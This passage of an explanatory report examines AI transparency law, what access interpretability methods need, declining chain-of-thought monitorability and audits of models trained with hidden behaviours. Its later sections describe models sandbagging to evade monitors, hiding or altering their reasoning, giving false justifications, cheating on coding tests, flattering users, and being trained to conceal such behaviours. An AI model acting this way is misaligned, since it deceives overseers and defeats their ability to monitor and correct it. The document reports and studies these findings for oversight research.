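The drafters acknowledged part of the problem in Recital 104, which states that an open-source release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data. Developers of these models must therefore still publish a summary of the data and adopt a copyright policy. The exemption also does not apply to the most capable models, which the act classes as posing systemic risk. An EU code of practice deals with outside evaluators' access to those models. These limits reduce the damage considerably, but the exemption still excuses a developer from documenting one thing because it has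 published another.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) avoids this confusion, although its title could easily mislead because "transparency" here means disclosure. Developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a report when they release it, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The act doesn't require any developer to let outsiders examine the weights or to explain how the model produces its outputs.

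Developers also can't satisfy these duties under SB 53 by publishing weights. The act defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, so a developer that releases its weights has to write the same report as one that sells access through an API. The act gets developers to disclose the information it requires, but it doesn't make frontier models understandable.

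### When an explanation takes the place of disclosure

Companies and governments can also make the opposite substitution by explaining a system while keeping it secret. The European Commission's expert group on AI made this easier when it defined transparency as including traceability, explainability and communication. Under that definition, an organization that explains its system well can call itself transparent without showing it to anyone.

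The tactic is older than AI. Under pressure to be more open, the European Central Bank argued in its annual reports that transparency means releasing information and structuring it so that the public can understand it. The argument has some merit, since few people want to read raw policy documents. But structuring information also lets an institution decide what the public needs in order to understand a decision, and leave out the rest.

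With AI, a company can automate the selection. It builds a simpler model that imitates the original's outputs, and takes its explanations from the simpler model. It can then give customers those explanations while keeping the original model, its code and its training data private. The simpler model may rely on different factors from the original. Such techniques also often disagree, so the company can choose the one that makes it look best. Engineers find these methods useful for debugging because they can compare the explanations with the original model, which customers can't do.

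People can reasonably prefer explanations to disclosure, because source code is useless to most people affected by a decision, and publishing the details of a fraud detector could help fraudsters. But disclosure can help even people who never read the files, because journalists, lawyers and academics can read them on their behalf, as Rudin and colleagues did with ProPublica's data. Those readers can do very little with an explanation written by the company.

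In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess claims, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. The authorities wrongly accused families of fraud. Some families went bankrupt, and thousands of children ended up in foster care. When parents challenged the system, officials told them that the algorithm's inputs were inaccessible, and reportedly justified decisions by saying "because the algorithm said so".

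A better explanation of each decision might have been kinder, but it could also have made a discriminatory system sound reasonable. A list of the algorithm's inputs would have given the parents' lawyers somewhere to start, even if nobody could explain how the algorithm combined them. The Netherlands Court of Auditors has found that ministries that outsource their algorithms often know little about them, so their officials may not be able to provide either an explanation or a list of inputs.

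Article 13 of the EU's AI Act leaves room for this kind of substitution. It requires high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for benefits, to be "sufficiently transparent" for the organizations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. "Transparent" is about understanding here, unlike in recital 102, and a developer could meet either standard without meeting the other.

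The act does not specify how much understanding is enough. A developer might explain how the system reaches its outputs, or it might supply a guide to reading the scores, with a warning about known biases. It must also provide instructions on matters such as accuracy and limitations, much of which it can compile by testing the outputs alone. Market regulators can obtain training data and, under certain conditions, source code, but they must generally keep trade secrets confidential. A bank could therefore use a system lawfully with only a modest idea of how it works, and the bank's customers would learn even less.

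The EU's Court of Justice dealt with both substitutions in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated her as not creditworthy enough. EU data protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the dispute was about what that phrase meant.

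The court held that the agency could not satisfy this duty just by handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that the customer could understand which of her data it had used and how. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result.

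The court also ruled on trade secrets. Without that part of the ruling, the agency could have made up a plausible explanation and kept its formula secret. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. National law cannot give trade secrets automatic priority. Someone other than the company can therefore compare its explanation with the real calculation, which a rejected customer could never do with only a letter.

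The court objected to complex formulas, so for the five-item arrest score that Rudin describes, the formula and one worked example would probably be enough explanation. A credit agency with a more complicated score can at least find out what its own software does. A lender that used a large language model to make the same decisions would find it much harder to explain them. It could hand over the weights, which would not count as an explanation, or prompt the model to explain its decisions, but the reasons it gave might not be the principles "actually applied". To comply with the ruling, the lender might well have to use a simpler model.

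## What each interpretability method needs to be given

A data protection authority checking a lender's explanation of its language model would need different levels of access for different checks. It could run extra loan applications through the model with only an ordinary account, but to find out whether the model's middle layers represent an applicant's postcode, it would need the numbers those layers compute.

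*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts the access researchers use into five categories: sampling a model's outputs, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and learning how the developer made it. Michaelov and colleagues ask which scientific conclusions each kind of access can support, and conclude that a closed model is never enough for mechanistic interpretability and open weights are only sometimes enough.

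### Text only

A researcher who can only submit prompts and read the answers can change one thing in a prompt and see whether the answer changes. To test whether the lender's model reacts to postcodes, the researcher could submit a thousand pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode. A consistent difference in the answers would show that the postcode matters, but not how the model uses it.

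Text is also enough for an existence proof. If a closed model solves a problem once, then some system can solve it, whatever the model's details. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for existence proofs, for generating solutions that people can verify independently, such as mathematical proofs, and for studying how commercial products affect their users.

Most research aims for lasting conclusions, which are hard to reach with closed models. One obstacle, which Michaelov and colleagues call the **versioning problem**, is that a product name does not identify a fixed model. When they wrote, "GPT-4o" covered three dated versions. OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, and their scores on a test of recognizing prime numbers changed by as much as 60%. Neither version of GPT-3.5 is still available, so nobody can repeat that comparison. Even a single version can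 behave differently on different hardware, or if the company rounds the weights to save memory, and companies rarely disclose either. A provider could fix much of this by letting customers choose an exact version and promising to keep it available, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of none that offered both with adequate assurances.

The **credit-assignment problem** is that customers see the behaviour of a whole product, and the language model is only one part of it. A model connected to a calculator does better at arithmetic than the same model alone, so a researcher who sees only the answers might look for an arithmetic mechanism that the network does not have. Hidden system prompts cause a similar problem because small changes in a prompt can noticeably change a model's performance. The software that picks each token adds to the problem because companies generally do not reveal their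 method. Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable way around this unless the provider offers the language model alone, as OpenAI once did with GPT-3.

For some purposes, the whole product is the right thing to test. If a lender's system penalizes a rejected loan applicant's postcode, she has been harmed whether the model or a filter is at fault. But she could not tell from the test which one to fix.

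### Log-probabilities

Log-probabilities let a researcher measure preferences that don't appear in a model's answer. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater to use instead. Leaves would work as the filling, but water would not. The model's most likely next word is probably a more ordinary one, such as "clothes", so its answer does not reveal whether it assigns "leaves" a higher probability than "water".

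Suppose the model gives "leaves" a probability of 0.002 and "water" a probability of 0.00001 (invented figures). The log-probabilities are about −6.2 and −11.5, and the gap of 5.3 means that "leaves" is 200 times as likely. Someone with text access could try to estimate this ratio by running the prompt repeatedly, but "water" would appear only about once in 100,000 runs. Asking the model for the two probabilities is quicker but unreliable, because a model cannot directly read its own output probabilities and the figures it writes may not match them. A doctor who wanted to know how confident a model was in its diagnosis would face the same difficulty.

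Michaelov and colleagues call this the **information-restriction problem**. The researcher has to be able to get the log-probability of a chosen token. An interface that returns log-probabilities for only the top few tokens hardly helps, because neither "leaves" nor "water" is likely to be among them.

Providers have a security reason for this limit. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns, citing 2024 research, that log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and details of its architecture. A company that treats its architecture as a trade secret may therefore return only a few log-probabilities, or none. Charnock and colleagues still want evaluators to have them, because log-probabilities give more accurate estimates of a model's capabilities and tendencies than repeated sampling does.

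The logit lens requires h, the activations at the chosen layer, and W_U, the unembedding matrix, which produces the token scores. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether "Paris" already has the highest score at layer 25 of a model with 50 layers, 5,000 activations per position and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Then h contains 5,000 numbers and W_U contains 500 million. An API that returns the top five log-probabilities supplies only five numbers, all calculated after layer 50. Even all 100,000 log-probabilities would not show whether "Paris" led at layer 25, because very different calculations in the middle layers could produce the same final probabilities.

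The method needs access to the middle of the model, but the researcher does not need to possess h or W_U. The provider could apply the lens on its own machines and return the top five tokens at each layer with their log-probabilities, for a total of 250 tokens. This would still reveal the number of layers, and possibly more, but much less than releasing the weights would.

### Activations and attention patterns

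Researchers can train both probes and sparse autoencoders on recorded activations. A probe for "spider" might need activations from a few thousand prompts, but a sparse autoencoder needs far more text because it has to learn a whole dictionary of patterns. With 5,000 activations per token, a million tokens produce 5 billion activations at a single layer. An interface designed for one prompt at a time could work well for training a probe but be almost useless for training a sparse autoencoder.

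Bucknall and Trager note that a researcher could also train a probe on activations without seeing their exact values. Researchers gave different answers when they asked whether outsiders could do interpretability this way. One thought that some structures in models were understood well enough for researchers to map where a model processes something without knowing the actual activations. Another objected that any such arrangement would reveal a lot about the architecture, including the number and sizes of the layers.

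Releasing the activations themselves is riskier for providers. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to a model's activations can approximately infer its weights. A company that wants to keep its weights secret would therefore probably have to limit how many activations it returned.

Attention patterns require less data, at least for short prompts. But an interface that returned these patterns and no other activations would serve researchers poorly, because it would leave out the information stored at each position.

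### Gradients

Saliency maps, circuit tracing and the Jacobian lens all depend on gradients, which measure how much later numbers in the model's calculation change when earlier ones change slightly.

One could estimate gradients by slightly changing one number at a time and rerunning the model after each change. Seven tokens with 5,000 numbers each would take 35,000 extra runs. Someone with the weights can use standard software to work backwards from the output and calculate all 35,000 gradients in a single pass. A text interface does not allow even the slow method, because a customer can replace "France" with "China" but cannot move the numbers for "France" one per cent of the way towards those for "China".

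Gradients with respect to the weights show how training on a particular example would alter the model. Researchers who also have the training data can use these gradients to look for the training examples that contributed to a behaviour.

### Editing activations and weights

Reading a model's internals and editing them are separate permissions. Bucknall and Trager point out that researchers can ablate part of a model and learn from the change in its behaviour without knowing the values they deleted. A provider could offer a command such as "set head 12 in layer 30 to zero" and return only the new answer.

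Researchers need editing to test a proposed mechanism, as they did with the two exclusive-or networks. For a transformer, a researcher might run the France prompt and the same prompt about China, then copy the output of one attention head from the second run into the first. If "Beijing" becomes much more likely, that head probably carries information about the country. If nothing changes, the head may be irrelevant, or another part of the model may have compensated for it.

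A researcher with the weights can also edit them permanently. To test whether a particular grid of weights stores the capital of France, they could alter that grid and check whether the model gets the capital wrong but still answers other questions correctly.

Some providers let customers fine-tune closed models, which also changes the weights. But the customer chooses only the examples and perhaps a few settings, and the training procedure determines which weights change. Fine-tuning can show that a model is able to learn a behaviour, or that it has an ability that it had refused to use, but it therefore cannot test a claim about one attention head. Researchers told Bucknall and Trager that they also wanted details of the fine-tuning procedure, because without them they could not properly compare the effects on different models.

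### Training data and checkpoints

Anyone who downloads a model's weights and has enough hardware can use all of the methods above. Open weights also solve the versioning problem, since a stored copy does not change. They let researchers run the language model without the rest of a product. Michaelov and colleagues still judge open weights only "sometimes" sufficient for mechanistic interpretability, because some research questions are about how a mechanism arose.

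For the spider prompt, researchers can swap activations to find out whether a model uses "spider" as an intermediate step before answering "8". But they need the training data to find out whether it learned this from many facts about animals or from a riddle that appeared thousands of times on the web. They need checkpoints saved during training to find out when the mechanism formed, and several training runs with different random starting points to find out whether the same mechanism forms every time.

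Researchers who lack information about a model's training can also accept an explanation that seems to fit but is wrong. Bucknall and Trager describe an author, writing as "janus", whose explanation of some odd behaviour in an OpenAI model assumed that OpenAI had trained the model on human feedback. After publication, several credible sources told the author that OpenAI had not, so the explanation no longer applied. In another case, a research team decided not to compare two families of OpenAI models because nobody outside the company could tell whether the families had the same starting point.

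Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as models whose developers have published data, training code and checkpoints as well as weights. These models are excellent for studying how mechanisms develop. But they are much smaller than the leading closed models, and an explanation of a mechanism in OLMo might not apply to Astra.

These kinds of access are not strictly ordered. Checkpoints rank near the top because developers seldom publish them, but a company could let outsiders prompt old checkpoints without showing them any internals. Charnock and colleagues list this under black-box access. An evaluator could use it to find out when a behaviour appeared, but not what changed inside the model.

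### What researchers asked for

Bucknall and Trager checked these needs against practice by recording what access was used in 66 AI safety papers published from 2020 to early 2023. Of the 25 papers on interpretability, 14 studied models that the researchers or their organizations had built, nine used open-source models and two combined several kinds of access. None relied on an API alone, compared with five of the 15 papers on evaluating models.

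| Main affiliation | Papers | Own organization's model | API only | Open-source model | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 37 | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Academia | 18 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Both | 10 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Independent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures overstate how much of the field worked inside companies, because the search began with the publications of five AI organizations and then added papers that cited them. The zero for interpretability is more reliable, and it arose because no API of the time offered what the methods required.

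Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all mainly academics, said that access often decided which projects they pursued. One said that interpretability researchers would "need everything", at least at the current level of understanding. Another said that "all the techniques are based on activations".

Having the weights of a weaker model did not always help. One interviewee wanted to study how models keep track of variables, for example when a user lets x stand for one word and y for another. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did this easily, but the large open models at the time struggled. The researcher wondered whether it was worth looking for the mechanism in a model that could hardly do the task. Open-weight models have improved greatly since then, so the example is dated, but the same difficulty now applies to abilities that only the newest closed models have.

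The report recommended that companies build special APIs for research, with log-probabilities, stable versions, fine-tuning and more information about each model. It left out reading and editing internals, which were essential for interpretability according to its own interviews. Bucknall and Trager excluded them because internals are sensitive and the methods were immature. One interviewee had said that no technique could yet handle the largest models. Anthropic's experiments on Claude Opus 4.5 have since made immaturity a weaker reason, but sensitivity is as strong a reason as before because activations can still reveal weights.

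### Reasoning text is output, and also part of the calculation

A reasoning model's chain of thought is difficult to place on this ladder. It is text, so Charnock and colleagues classify access to it as black-box. But the model also uses it to reach the answer, because each token becomes input for the next. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) compares it with activations for this reason. Training affects both the reasoning text and activations only through the quality of the final answer. The text may therefore contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

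Most customers of closed models see only a summary of the model's reasoning, or nothing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* lists three models from other developers that gave access to the full text: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek R1 model and Kimi K2 Thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was closed, so its customers could read all of its reasoning but none of its activations. Summaries add a source of error, because when one doesn't mention a consideration, customers cannot tell whether the model left it out of its reasoning or the summary omitted it.

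When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it gave three reasons for hiding the model's raw reasoning: user experience, competitive advantage and keeping open the option of monitoring it. If customers could see the reasoning, OpenAI would be under pressure to train the model to make it polite and presentable, and the text would then be worse evidence of misbehaviour. Showing it could also help competitors. Bucknall and Trager had already noted that rivals could cheaply copy some abilities by training on a stronger model's outputs, and worked reasoning gives them more to copy than answers do.

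These reasons are weaker for an outside evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement, and some evaluators have seen the raw text. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, had access to a version of GPT-5 with visible reasoning. According to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asked METR to use only OpenAI's models to monitor the transcripts. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, worked under a similar temporary condition. AISI said the condition made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

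The restriction matters because evaluators use other models as monitors, since nobody can read all of this text by hand. AISI warned that models from the same family might have the same blind spots. In one of its simulations, GPT-6.2 Astra failed to flag 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. When the monitor also received the full chain of thought, it missed 51%. OpenAI's system card does not give the number of records or explain the increase. The monitor may have accepted a plausible excuse in the reasoning, but a monitor from another company might have accepted it too. AISI could have tested this if it had been free to use a rival company's model.

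The raw text is still worth having. OpenAI's own tests found that monitors did far better with the chain of thought than with actions and outputs alone, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. The text can also contain information that the answers do not. According to Exame, OpenAI checked how often six of its models wrote that they suspected they were being tested. The rate ranged by model from 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, and from 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes OpenAI analysed from real use of its coding tool, Codex. An evaluator who saw only the answers could easily mistake good behaviour during a test for good behaviour in general.

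### Why the raw text is not the mechanism

Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408". If the model relied on these steps, the text accurately outlines its method, but it doesn't explain how the model got from "17 × 4 =" to "68". The model computed that step in its layers, and explaining it requires activations and interventions, as does explaining how "France" leads to "Paris".

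The outline may also be inaccurate. In an April 2025 study described by Exame, Anthropic's researchers added hints about the answers to test questions and looked for cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do so, and often justified their choices with false reasons without mentioning the hint.

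Leaving out a hint is not as bad as inventing a reason. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued in a 2026 conference paper that a hint can shape the written steps even if the text never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. The low percentages therefore show that a factor missing from the text may still have influenced the answer, not that most reasoning text is made up. For example, a lender's model could reject an applicant because of her postcode but write only about her income.

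Newer models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. AISI had models answer mathematics problems without showing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but the increase is large. All of this reasoning happened in the activations, so someone who has only the text cannot follow it.

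Models' reasoning text is also less spontaneous than it was. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. OpenAI found this limitation reassuring because a model that cannot control its reasoning text will find it hard to hide anything there. Six months later, the limitation no longer applied to its newest model. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions to alter its reasoning text in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. AISI likewise found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content, but they could rarely keep this up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words.

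### The decline in Astra's monitorability

**Monitorability** is a looser standard than interpretability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. For example, a monitor can catch a model stealing a password without anyone knowing how the model came to do it.

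Astra did worse than its predecessors even by this standard. Its system card reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. A passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* explains that OpenAI meant Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information when the model misbehaved. OpenAI ran some tests without interfering and others with an incentive for Astra to evade the monitors. With the incentive, Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught. Financial Express adds that in some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings, Astra used its tools without writing any reasoning.

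OpenAI noted that these results came largely from tests in which it had told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. It had also seen no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text. This suggests that Astra may be able to evade monitors only on tasks that need little reasoning, though the mathematics results imply that the range of such tasks is growing.

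The decline probably has several causes. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), an OpenAI study, found that models that started out better at predicting text could reason better without text, and that some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their chain of thought. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they still expect more intelligent models to become harder to monitor.

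Architecture is the cause that worries some outsiders most. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which run activations through the same layers several times and so do more computation per token. The experts Fortune spoke to worried less about Astra than about the precedent. They fear that if other companies take the technique further, models may eventually reason in ways that are completely opaque to people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organization, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

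AISI's pre-release tests of new models also support this. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Permission to read the raw chain of thought is therefore becoming less useful to outside evaluators. Reading it gave them a good view of how GPT-5 planned its actions, but gives them a poorer view of how Astra does. OpenAI is now investigating activation monitoring as an addition to reading the text. Its own staff can do this, but outside evaluators who want to check the results or try a different method will need to read activations too.

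The table lists what each kind of access makes possible and who normally has it.

| Access | Methods it makes possible | Customer of a closed model | Someone with downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Behavioural experiments, existence proofs | Yes | Yes |
| Raw chain of thought | Monitoring, tests of whether the text is faithful | Seldom | Yes, for reasoning models |
| Log-probabilities | Comparing chosen words or sentences, measuring confidence | For some models, a few top tokens | Yes, for every token |
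| Attention patterns | Clues to where information travels | No | Yes |
| Activations | Probes, sparse autoencoders, logit lens (with the unembedding matrix) | No | Yes |
| Gradients | Saliency maps, circuit tracing, Jacobian lens | No | Yes |
| Editing activations | Ablation, steering, patching | No | Yes |
| Editing weights | Testing where a model stores a fact, targeted fine-tuning | Only the provider's fine-tuning service, for some models | Yes |
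| Training data and checkpoints | Tracing where a mechanism came from and when it formed | No | Only if the developer publishes them |

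## Whether deeper access yields more understanding: evidence from audits

Deeper access lets outside evaluators use more methods, but does not guarantee that they will learn more about the model. Researchers have begun to measure how much access helps by training models to misbehave in secret and comparing how often auditors with different kinds of access discover what is wrong.

### Two positions from 2024

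Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box audits, which rely on queries alone, are not rigorous enough. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter and can easily miss a jailbreak or a backdoor. Developers who know what the tests will be can also train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. As far as Casper and colleagues knew, outside audits of the leading models had until then been mostly black-box. They wanted auditors to state their level of access, because readers cannot interpret a clean result without knowing it. They also wanted the most demanding audits to have the deepest access.

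While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, also from 2024, treats black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should get. If a hiring tool ranks a woman's application below an identical one from a man, that ranking is direct evidence of how the tool behaves. Auditors who find something suspicious in the training data still have to show that it affected the rankings. Black-box tests also cost less, don't expose trade secrets, and still work after the developer retrains the model or replaces it with a different kind.

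The paper proposes deciding whether auditors need more than this by treating an audit as a statistical test. The auditor presumes, for example, that the hiring tool does not discriminate, and sets how often the test may wrongly reject that presumption. They can then work out whether queries could supply enough evidence.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* accepts that black-box access is "not always sufficient" and that it cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful. The papers differ mainly on how much access an auditor should get by default. The right default depends partly on how often access to a model's internals reveals something that queries miss.

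### Fifty-six models with something to hide

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each version played a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and had one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some flattered every user, some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

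Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models to show each behaviour. Two learned it from sample conversations, and two from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown it. At first many of the models confessed to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The lighter form of this training used conversations with the confessions edited out. The tougher form also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

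The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned a PRISM-4 model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model judged whether any of the ten was right. Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 sets of tools and ran the investigator 16 times on every model with each set, for a total of 896 runs per set.

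| What the investigator had | Permission needed beyond chat | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | None | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, an automated tester | None | 30.9% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | Writing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | Having the model write the user's message | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | Sending raw text without any chat format | 58.0% |
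| Chat and honesty steering | Changing activations | 22.3% |

"Scaffolded" means a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and gave the investigator all the results. Without this help, the same three techniques succeeded in 34.5 to 35.0% of runs, no better than chat.

Five of the 13 sets of tools included a white-box tool: a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, an activation oracle (a second model trained to answer questions about activations) or one of two kinds of steering. How much these tools helped depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. With the lighter secrecy training, the five tools raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models that had learned from documents. On models that had learned from conversations, the success rate was about 34% with or without the tools. After the tougher secrecy training, the investigator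 did between 3 and 4 percentage points worse with white-box tools than with chat alone.

Across all four groups, these gains and losses roughly cancel out. However, the average includes honesty steering, which is meant to make the model more truthful but hurt results badly. The other four tools average about 3 points above chat, a small gain and far less than the scaffolded text tools achieved.

Those text tools were not reliable either. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because it resembles their training. On models trained on conversations and given the tougher secrecy training, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse than chat. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which group most closely resembles future frontier models.

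In one case, the model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight with the sparse autoencoder, which found features related to AI governance and led the investigator to ask about AI policy. The investigator succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or text completion.

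No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. But when the investigator had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model generated users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

### Evidence that the investigator could not use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence about a hidden behaviour without making the investigator more successful. They call this the **tool-to-agent gap**.

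In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it. When it could prefill the model's answers, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing new.

Other tools distracted the investigators. Those that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering models toward honesty made them report faults they did not have, and the investigators followed up on these false reports.

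Even relevant evidence did not always lead to the right guess. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder picked out a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked whether the model was cheating on the tests.

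These are partly failures of the investigator, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve. The text tools had the same problem until someone built scaffolding for them. With it, text completion went from no better than chat to the best tool in the study, although the access it required had not changed. Better scaffolding might similarly improve the white-box tools, although they already had some help, including several stages of filtering to remove noise.

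### Permissions behind the "black-box" tools

Sheshadri and colleagues class the three most successful tools (prefilling, user sampling and text completion) as black-box because they read only text. But someone with an ordinary chat window could not use any of them. A provider can block prefilling by rejecting requests that contain the start of an answer, and it can block the other two by putting everything a customer sends into its own chat format. Petri's conversations and plain chat don't need the provider to allow either kind of input.

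Sheshadri and colleagues did not have to request these permissions because they had Llama's weights and controlled the format. An outside auditor of a closed model would have to negotiate for them. AuditBench therefore gives less reason than its headline result suggests to think that ordinary customer access is enough. The investigator with only that access failed in nearly two thirds of runs.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the extra permissions, because the study did not test scaffolded chat, in which a helper model would send 100 varied questions in the normal chat format. Petri comes closest, but it worked from a fixed list of scenarios, many of them about high-stakes sabotage. If scaffolded chat did almost as well as scaffolded text completion, the benefit would come mainly from asking more varied questions, which any customer can do.

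### When the model explains itself

White-box tools can also get credit for information that an auditor could have obtained by asking. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate what the tools add from what an auditor could learn by asking. The researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each copy was given ten facts about a car, a film or a request to an AI system, and its rule depended on between one and four of them. In one example, the model answers "yes" when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

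A third of the models were trained to give the true rule as their reason, a third to give false reasons based on unrelated facts, and a third to give no reasons. The auditor, again made of language models, saw the model's decisions on ten cases and had to predict its decisions on 90 others. The auditor could also be given either the model's own explanation or the output of a white-box tool.

| Added to the ten cases | Model gives no reasons | Model gives true reasons | Model gives false reasons |
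|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The figures are average prediction accuracy, with a margin of error of about ±2 points. In this experiment, relevance patching is a refined gradient-based method for scoring how much each fact mattered.

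When the model gave its true reasons, asking it worked at least as well as any white-box tool. But the auditors with white-box tools never saw the model's explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the tools would add anything to it. Asking also required permission to prefill the model's answer, because Zhong and colleagues got the explanations by starting the answer with "yes, because" or "no, because".

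When the model gave no reasons or false ones, the two gradient methods improved predictions by about 3 to 5 points, and the other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit. Auditors who relied on a false explanation did slightly worse than those who had only the ten cases. Relevance patching scored about the same in all three columns, which may be its most useful property because auditors of a real model do not know which column applies.

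Accuracy also understates how much the gradient methods revealed. Zhong and colleagues checked whether the auditor's rule named the right facts, using a score that penalizes both missing and extra facts. When the auditor had no explanations from the model, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%. The auditor often identified which facts mattered but not the exact cut-off, such as whether the rule required a risk above 60 or above 70.

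The tool helped most when cases were scarce. When the auditor had only three cases to learn from, and either no explanation or a false one, relevance patching was about 10 points ahead of the cases alone. That lead shrank as the auditor got more cases. To some extent, deeper access substitutes for more queries, so it would be more useful to an auditor who can test a model for only an afternoon than to one who can query it for months.

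### A limit on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any tool. Take an auditor who already has the cases, the model's explanation and a new input, and let I be the extra information that the tool's output carries about the model's decision on that input. Then:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

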